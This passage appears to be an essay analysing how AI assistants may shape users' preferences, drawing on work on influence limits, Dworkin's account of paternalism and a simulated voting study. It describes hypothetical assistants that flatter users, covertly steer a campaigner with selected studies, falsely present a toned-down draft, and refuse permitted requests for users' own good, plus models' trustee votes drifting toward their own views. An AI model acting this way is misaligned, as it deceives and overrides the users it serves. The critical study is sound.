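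One cautious rule is that an AI should do something only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this condition unambiguous desirability, and it extends Pettigrew's test to longer series of actions. They illustrate it with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rate staying undecided as worst, so an assistant may encourage either career.

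The same rule would stop the system from influencing Bob, but it would also leave Diana on her sofa. If the campaigner's January self rates leaving below being left alone, the rule would stop the assistant from persuading him, whether or not the assistant's arguments were fair. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and concluded that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

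### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that an assistant can't avoid influencing people and that a rule that usually recommends inaction is of little use. They propose that a system estimate a person's well-being over a whole series of interactions and try to improve it, within limits on how the system changes her along the way.

They call one of these limits reflective endorsement. Let τ be everything that happened between the person and the system, and θ_T her preferences at the end. The limit is

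D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is how dissatisfied she is with τ, judged by her final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will accept. The formula doesn't require her to have thought at length, so it is closer to a hindsight rating than its name suggests. On its own it also permits engineered approval. Influenced Bob would not want anything to have gone differently, so D is zero, and a system could meet the limit by changing him until he is satisfied.

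Kanwal and Tran propose four other limits, of which bounded influence is the most relevant. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention, and cap both the gap at any time and the sum of the gaps. Suppose the assistant lowers the campaigner's support for the law by one point a week on a scale of 100, and that support would not change under the baseline. A cap of 5 on the gap would stop the assistant in the sixth week, so it could not avoid the limit by changing the campaigner's views slowly.

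But the cap limits the size of a change regardless of its quality. A fair teacher who moved him just as far would exceed it in the same week. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor, which allows more change. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore decides how much persuasion is acceptable. The formula also compares averages, so it would show no gap for an assistant that was equally likely to push him 30 points in either direction.

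Another limit, epistemic integrity, forbids a system from increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that affect someone's preferences. This would stop the assistant from showing him selected studies if they raised his confidence from 50 to 98 per cent when the evidence supported only 50. The limit would not cover an assistant that persuaded him to care more about his evenings and less about other people's wages, because Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement.

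Selective correction could also go undetected. Suppose he has ten false beliefs about the minimum wage, five that favour his campaign and five that count against it. If an assistant corrects only the five that favour his campaign, none of his beliefs becomes less accurate, but his overall view becomes lopsided. To detect this, the developer would have to check his overall verdict on the law, and there may be no agreed standard for that.

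The remaining two limits offer less protection. Inner coherence limits how much a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values can conflict. A man who has happily abandoned his cause and the values behind it has no such conflict, so this limit might even favour completing the change. Empowerment under uncertainty requires a system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. This would discourage the assistant from hurrying him out of the campaign while he is wavering, but the protection weakens as the assistant becomes more certain of his new preferences, including those the assistant produced.

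Together, the limits would block large shifts and shifts that rest on plain factual error, provided someone outside the system can measure them. That condition is hard to meet because an assistant would have to infer his beliefs and preferences from the same conversations in which it influences them. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave open the baselines, the tolerances and which changes count as improvements. They report no test of it on people.

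*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes making the requirements stricter as a system's power over preferences grows. Besides reflective endorsement, it lists disclosure, reversibility, independent measures of well-being, and contestability, meaning that people can challenge what the system does. These additions are useful because most don't depend on approval that the system may have shaped.

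### Representatives shape opinions too

Political theorists know this problem. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), Lisa Disch argued that constituents' preferences form partly through representation. Politicians, parties and campaign groups tell people which issues matter, who is on their side and what they stand to lose. So on many questions, constituents have no opinions formed independently of their representative that we could compare with his actions to test whether he is responsive.

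Disch thought we should ask whether a political system encourages people to question and contest the claims representatives make about them, rather than conclude that all political influence is manipulation. This moves the test from the origin of an opinion to the conditions in which people hold it.

Rival voices provide some of those conditions. If a government tells voters that flood defences are a waste of money, the opposition, engineers and people in flooded streets all have reasons to reply. In experiments that Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault published in 2004, people who heard only one side's framing of an issue tended to move towards that side, while those who heard both chose positions closer to the values they already held. Real voters rarely hear both sides presented so neatly, and rivals can overlook the same problem or agree to avoid a subject. But politicians at least have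 opponents who can hear what they say and gain by exposing false claims.

A user of one assistant has much less of this protection. Nobody else hears the conversation, so no opponent can point out which studies the assistant left out. The assistant may also adapt its arguments to what he has told it over the year, which a politician speaking to a crowd can't do. He can still talk to his wife or his fellow campaigners, though he may do so less if the assistant is always available and more agreeable. He can also try a rival product, but he first has to suspect that something is missing, and the rival may have learned from similar ratings. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested came from several competing developers, and on average they still sided with users more often than people did.

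Developers could supply some of the missing opposition by having the assistant tell the campaigner when it has mostly presented one side, and link to the best opposing case, written by people who believe it. Outside researchers could run the same year of conversations with simulated users who start on opposite sides, and publish the views each ends up with. The campaigner could then compare his own satisfaction with evidence that didn't come from the assistant.

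## Paternalism under each target

If an assistant shows the campaigner the best opposing case, it corrects a problem he never complained about. Meaning well doesn't by itself make this paternalistic, though some people would call it that because he didn't ask for the help. If good intentions were enough, nearly every considerate act would be paternalistic.

### Dworkin's conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by failing to do it, if

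1. this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. the other person has not consented to it, and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare, or promote her interests, values or good.

The second condition covers people who don't know what is happening to them as well as people who object, since neither group has consented. The third condition excludes interference for somebody else's sake. Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to pin down. Lying to someone clearly interferes with her, and so does withholding information that she has a right to. But suppose a father thinks his daughter is bad with money and leaves her share of his estate to her brother, to spend in her best interests. She has no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin doubts that her father has interfered with her liberty or autonomy.

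Paternalism can be soft or hard. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist who cannot warn him would stop him to find out whether he knows about the danger, and let him go if he does. A hard paternalist may stop him even if he knows. Joel Feinberg, the philosopher most closely associated with the soft view, thought that when people are not choosing fully voluntarily, we may give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning. If they then make a voluntary choice, we have to respect it.

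Dworkin also separates mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A seatbelt law helps people who already care more about safety than convenience. A motorcyclist who cares more about the wind in his hair than about his safety has made no mistake about means, so anyone who makes him wear a helmet for his own good is rejecting his priorities.

### Flattery, objections, refusals and steering

Leaving out flattery is not paternalistic. If the assistant doesn't tell the woman that she is completely right and her brother is selfish, she keeps all her options and loses no information, since the assistant doesn't know whether he is selfish. The campaigner likewise has no right to be told that his argument is unanswerable.

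Flattering users is more open to the charge of paternalism. One of Dworkin's opening examples is a teacher who is less than honest with a student about the student's lack of philosophical ability. An assistant that overpraised a nervous writer's work to keep her spirits up could meet all three conditions. Most sycophancy probably fails the third, because models learn it from ratings, not because anyone believes it does users good.

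Volunteering an objection usually leaves people free to decide. Dworkin writes that a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy. Draft B's warning about one sentence is similar, as is telling the campaigner which findings his opponents will bring up. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more widely, to include interfering with someone's decision-making in a way that is indifferent to her values. An assistant that raised the same objection before every draft, after the user had asked it to stop, might be paternalistic in that sense.

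Now suppose the assistant refuses to write any angry message because it thinks one would be bad for her. She hasn't consented, and the refusal is for her own good, so the question is whether it interferes with her. She can still write the message herself, and like the daughter in Dworkin's example, she may have no claim to the help. But she may be paying for a product whose maker promised it would do what she asked. Whether the refusal is paternalistic therefore depends on what she is entitled to.

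She can at least get round an open refusal easily. If the assistant gives her the calm Draft C and claims it is the angriest wording that would work, it is deceiving her, which is clearly interference. A refusal meant to protect her brother may be right or wrong, but it isn't paternalistic towards her.

Feinberg's soft paternalism would let the assistant check whether she has noticed how cruel the sentence about her brother is. If she has read the warning and still wants the message, concern for her own good does not justify refusing to write it. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes the soft view as allowing interference only with choices people did not make "in a substantially voluntary way". Ordinary anger rarely makes a choice that involuntary, so it more easily justifies asking her a question than refusing her request.

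Her aims matter too. If she wants her brother to look after their father next weekend, an angry message may defeat her purpose, and the assistant can say so without questioning what she wants. But if she wants him to know how angry she is, the message does that, and an assistant that refused to help with it would be judging her aims.

Steering an opinion is the easiest of these acts to condemn. The assistant that spent a year selecting studies for the campaigner kept relevant evidence from him, and he couldn't consent because he didn't know. If its developer had trained it to do this in the belief that he would be happier at home with his children, all three conditions would hold. If the assistant had instead learned to do it because it earned higher ratings, the third would fail, because the manipulation wouldn't have been aimed at his good.

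### Momentary approval and the present self

A developer who trains on momentary approval seems to avoid paternalism completely, because they give people what they like without claiming to know better. Critics usually object that this favours what a person wants in the moment, when they may be tired or furious, and that training will teach the system to produce whatever the person cannot resist in that state.

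*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Similarly, when a woman rates an angry draft late in the evening, her rating may help determine what other people read in the morning.

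But the experiment doesn't show which choice was better. Infante and colleagues point out that we may find it odd that the time of day changes what people want next week, and still not know whether they ought to want an apple or a Mars bar. A defender of momentary approval can add that anger sometimes makes people see clearly. While she is furious, the woman may understand how badly her brother has let the family down, and then talk herself out of it by breakfast. Mill thought that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", and the woman's wishes this evening are as much her own as tomorrow's.

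That is a good reason to let her send the message, but a weaker reason to train on her rating, because training on it also changes the answers other people get. The developer also chose to ask for her rating in the evening rather than the next day. That choice isn't paternalistic if the developer made it for cost or convenience, but it still gives her judgment that evening more influence than her judgment the next day.

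### Hindsight and the later self

In a 1972 essay, Dworkin described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will eventually see that the restrictions were wise. A developer who trains an assistant on users' hindsight judgments and lets it override their requests is making the same wager about adults. Even if a user is grateful later, she had not consented when the assistant acted.

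The people who are grateful for being overruled may also not be the only people overruled. Suppose 100 people ask for an angry message, and with hindsight 70 would regret sending it and 30 would be glad they had. If a developer trains on these hindsight ratings until the assistant always writes a calm message instead, the assistant overrules all 100 people to protect 70, even though the other 30 made no mistake. Dworkin calls paternalism impure when it interferes with more people than it protects, as when a government bans the manufacture of cigarettes to protect smokers.

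Simulated hindsight is harder for users to contest. If an AI writes a woman a calm message because a simulated version of her regretted sending the angry one, she can't find out whether she would have regretted it too. If she had sent the angry message and been glad, she could at least have told the developer.

A defender of hindsight ratings can reply that they don't require an assistant to override anyone. The developer could use them to teach the assistant when to add a warning to the message, which would leave the decision with each of the 100 people. The charge of paternalism is also weak when hindsight only reveals a fact. The customer who wanted a television for 3D films had already chosen her goal, and learning that the cheapest set can't play them doesn't overrule that choice.

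### "As judged by themselves"

A developer who aims at reflective endorsement can say that the user is still the judge, but with better information and less hurry. Economists have argued over a similar claim since Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein began to defend "libertarian paternalism" in 2003. They recommended nudges, which are changes to how choices are set up that predictably alter what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives.

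Their best-known example is a cafeteria. Customers take more of whatever food is displayed prominently, and the director has to put something in the prominent spots. Thaler and Sunstein argued that since she will influence people whatever she does, she should aim to make them better off, "as judged by themselves". She can't learn this judgement from what people buy, since that depends on her display. They therefore used as their standard the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

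Infante and colleagues call this method preference purification. A planner treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. Infante and colleagues object that the method treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, although nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

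In one of their examples, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for the value to double because of how the experimenters asked the question. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no true value.

Infante and colleagues also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. They see no reason to assume that SuperReasoner would be immune to this. Wanting cake depends partly on what catches the eye, and perfect reasoning need not produce a fixed desire for it.

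Some choices are plainly mistakes. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, a household that picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the household thinks. For many questions that people ask an assistant, the possible answers have no such ranking.

A designer's own preferences can shape his estimate of a person's considered interests. Suppose a developer asks the woman the next morning whether she would rather the assistant had stopped her from hurting her brother, and she says yes. She might also have said yes if the developer had asked whether she would rather have told him honestly how she felt. The developer's choice of question then determines what she "endorses". Likewise, a developer who corrects for anger but never for timidity will conclude that thoughtful people prefer calm messages. Full-information accounts of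 a person's good have the same weakness wherever the facts leave more than one answer open.

Sunstein replied to Sugden in 2018 that the standard works when people already know what they want, like a driver using a GPS to reach an address, and when they recognise that they have a self-control problem. He conceded that it doesn't give a single answer when people would be content with more than one outcome, or when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

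*The econ within or the econ above* offers a more philosophical defence, which distinguishes procedural rationality (how someone reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). On the structural account, purified preferences don't have to come from an inner agent. This answers the psychological objection, but attitudes can often be made consistent in several ways. The woman who wants both to wound her brother and to stay close to him could resolve the conflict by giving up either wish.

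Sunstein's reply covers her case reasonably well if she has said that she wants her brother's help next weekend. It doesn't cover the campaigner who could be content either staying in the campaign or leaving it, and whose satisfaction the assistant has engineered. Anthropic's phrase "would endorse on reflection" has the same limits.

A more cautious method, which Infante and colleagues attribute to Bernheim and Rangel, is to respect a person's choices when irrelevant changes don't affect them and to accept that the rest are ambiguous. A developer could ask the morning question in several ways, at different times of day, and train only on the answers that don't change. The developer would have less data to train on, but also less room to decide the answer for the person.

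### Estimated interests and the simulated voters

Training an assistant on estimates of a user's interests explicitly replaces her judgement with someone else's. If the assistant acts on that judgement for her own good and without telling her, it can easily meet all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. The best reply is that experts know more than users about many subjects, and that people may be better off if an assistant acts on that knowledge.

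*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this reply, and the worry behind the charge, with simulated votes on American policies. GPT-4o invented 100 voters with short biographies, including 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Ten of the policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage. Experts largely agreed on the other five, such as keeping fluoride in the water supply. The study also included each proposal worded the opposite way.

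The models Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini voted on behalf of these people. As a delegate, each model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how good a yes or a no would be for that person at different times, and a formula combined the estimates into a vote. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without assigning it a voter, and called this view the model's default.

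They used two formulas. In one, the model estimates a benefit u for each of six five-year periods, numbered from 0 to 5, and the total is

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

When α is 1, all 30 years count equally. When α is 0, only the first five count, so a high α means a long-term view. The other formula combines one short-term and one long-term estimate:

U = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

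In the formula as printed, an α of 1 means that only the short term counts. But Fulay and colleagues average the results of both methods and treat an α of 1 as the long-term end. The most likely explanation is that the printed formula has its weights reversed. If the actual calculation also reversed them, the averages would mix long-term votes with short-term ones.

One invented voter shows how much the weight can matter. Maria is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. When it estimated her interests instead, it gave a yes vote 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. If w is the weight on the long term, the totals are

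yes: 55 + 15w

no: 75 − 25w

The trustee votes yes when w is above one half. Maria's vote therefore depends on a number the designer chooses, even if every estimate is right.

On contested policies, votes agreed with the model's own default more often when it acted as a long-term trustee:

| Model | Agreement as delegate | Agreement as long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
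| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Most of this change came from Republican and poorer voters. Agreement with the default rose from 19 to 62 per cent among Republicans and fell from 92 to 86 per cent among Democrats. It rose from 54 to 76 per cent among people earning under $50,000, and from 73 to 78 per cent among those earning over $100,000.

On the policies where experts agree, acting as a trustee generally brought votes closer to the experts' views. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, and Republican agreement with the experts across the five policies rose from 68 to 87 per cent. GPT-4o mini's votes instead moved away from the experts' views on average, mainly because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

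The improvement is hard to attribute to expertise because the models' default positions almost always matched the experts'. A model that simply moved every voter towards its default position would have produced much the same result. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need policies on which a model's default is wrong and the experts are right.

Political bias may not explain all of the drift on contested policies either. GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her family, would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored the pension far higher for her, at 85 and 90 against 50 and 40, because she needs the money. The trustee prompts asked how each policy would affect the voter's own well-being, which leaves little room for principles about what government should do.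 A model that judges policies by personal benefit instead of principle would move many poor Republicans towards a pension, whether or not the model was politically biased. Margaret could still object that this judges her ends, as forcing a helmet on the motorcyclist does.

Support for raising the minimum wage, one of the contested policies, went from 65 per cent with GPT-4o as a delegate to 95 per cent with it as a trustee. When GPT-4o mini acted as a trustee, 99 per cent of its votes on raising the minimum wage were in favour, but so were 61 per cent of its votes on keeping it at its current level or lowering it. Its estimates therefore supported both policies for most voters. A campaigner should not rely on such a model to determine what he ought to believe about wages.

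No real people took part in the experiment, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted votes correctly or ask a real Margaret whether she would thank the trustee. The experiment is good evidence that a model's estimates of people's interests can drift towards its own opinions, but it doesn't show whether following those estimates would have made anyone better off.

### Remedies and what they ask of users

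The simplest remedy is for the assistant to explain its disagreement and leave the choice to the user, which also satisfies Pitkin's duty to explain. It could tell Maria that it expects her family to gain from universal healthcare over time, give its reasons, and still cast the vote she wants. Fulay and colleagues also think people should know when a system is acting as a trustee. Explaining disagreement works well for a single answer, but it can't cover the many small choices of tone and emphasis already settled during training.

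If a person consents in advance, Dworkin's second condition is not met. Some American employers ask employees to commit part of their future pay rises to a pension, because people find it easier to give up money they don't yet have. An assistant could likewise ask the woman, on a calm afternoon, whether she wants it to hold angry messages to her family until morning. Her consent would be informed and specific, unlike clicking "agree" on a request for permission to support her long-term flourishing, which a developer could use to justify almost anything.

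Settings let people choose how often an assistant challenges them, but many will never open them. When employers enrol staff in pension plans automatically and let them opt out, staff save more, partly because people tend to keep the arrangement they are given. Most users would therefore get the level of challenge the developer picked. Developers should be open about the default, but this may make little difference. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, telling people that the researchers had chosen a default because defaults usually work did not weaken its effect.

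Informing people without steering them is hard, because the wording of even accurate facts can influence what they choose. People are more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die. An assistant could give both figures, and could tell the campaigner how many studies find job losses and how many don't.

A user's own sense of whether an AI system has steered him would be a poor test. Fox and Tannenbaum found that people on the political left supported nudges when the examples had liberal aims and opposed the same nudges when the aims were conservative, while people on the right did the reverse. A developer should ask people on both sides of the minimum wage debate whether an answer about it is fair.

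All these remedies leave some of the work to users, who have to read the explanation, change the setting or notice the bias. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models mathematically how much users must do to correct a system through the way they use it. The user again has a considering self, who decides whether to engage, and an impulsive self, who decides for how long, and the system learns to offer whatever keeps people engaged longest. One example is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming them, even though this delays their progress.

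Suppose a useful session is worth 10 to a user and an affirming one is worth 8, and that enough other users prefer affirmation for the chatbot to offer it by default. To show that she wants something else, she has to turn down an affirming session and lose the 8 points. In return, she gains 2 points in every later session. If r(b) is the value of the useful session and r(a) the value of the tempting one, this is worth doing only if the number of sessions she effectively looks ahead is more than

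r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

If affirming sessions were worth 9, the user would have to look more than 10 sessions ahead, though she would lose less by accepting affirmation. Users who don't look far enough ahead keep accepting it, and the chatbot never learns that they would have been better off without it.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, because she can press it without giving up every affirming session. If those sessions last twice as long as useful ones and she loses 1 point by pressing the button, the required horizon falls from 5 sessions to 3.5. Pressing it has to take some effort, such as an extra click, so that it gives the chatbot more information than a careless tap would.

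Shirali did not test the model on people and assumed that users know what each kind of session is worth to them. The participants who described an endorsing AI model as objective did not know this, so they would have had no reason to press the button. A user sees only her own conversations, while a developer can compare thousands and follow up on how people fared, so it is unfair to leave her to find the problem herself.
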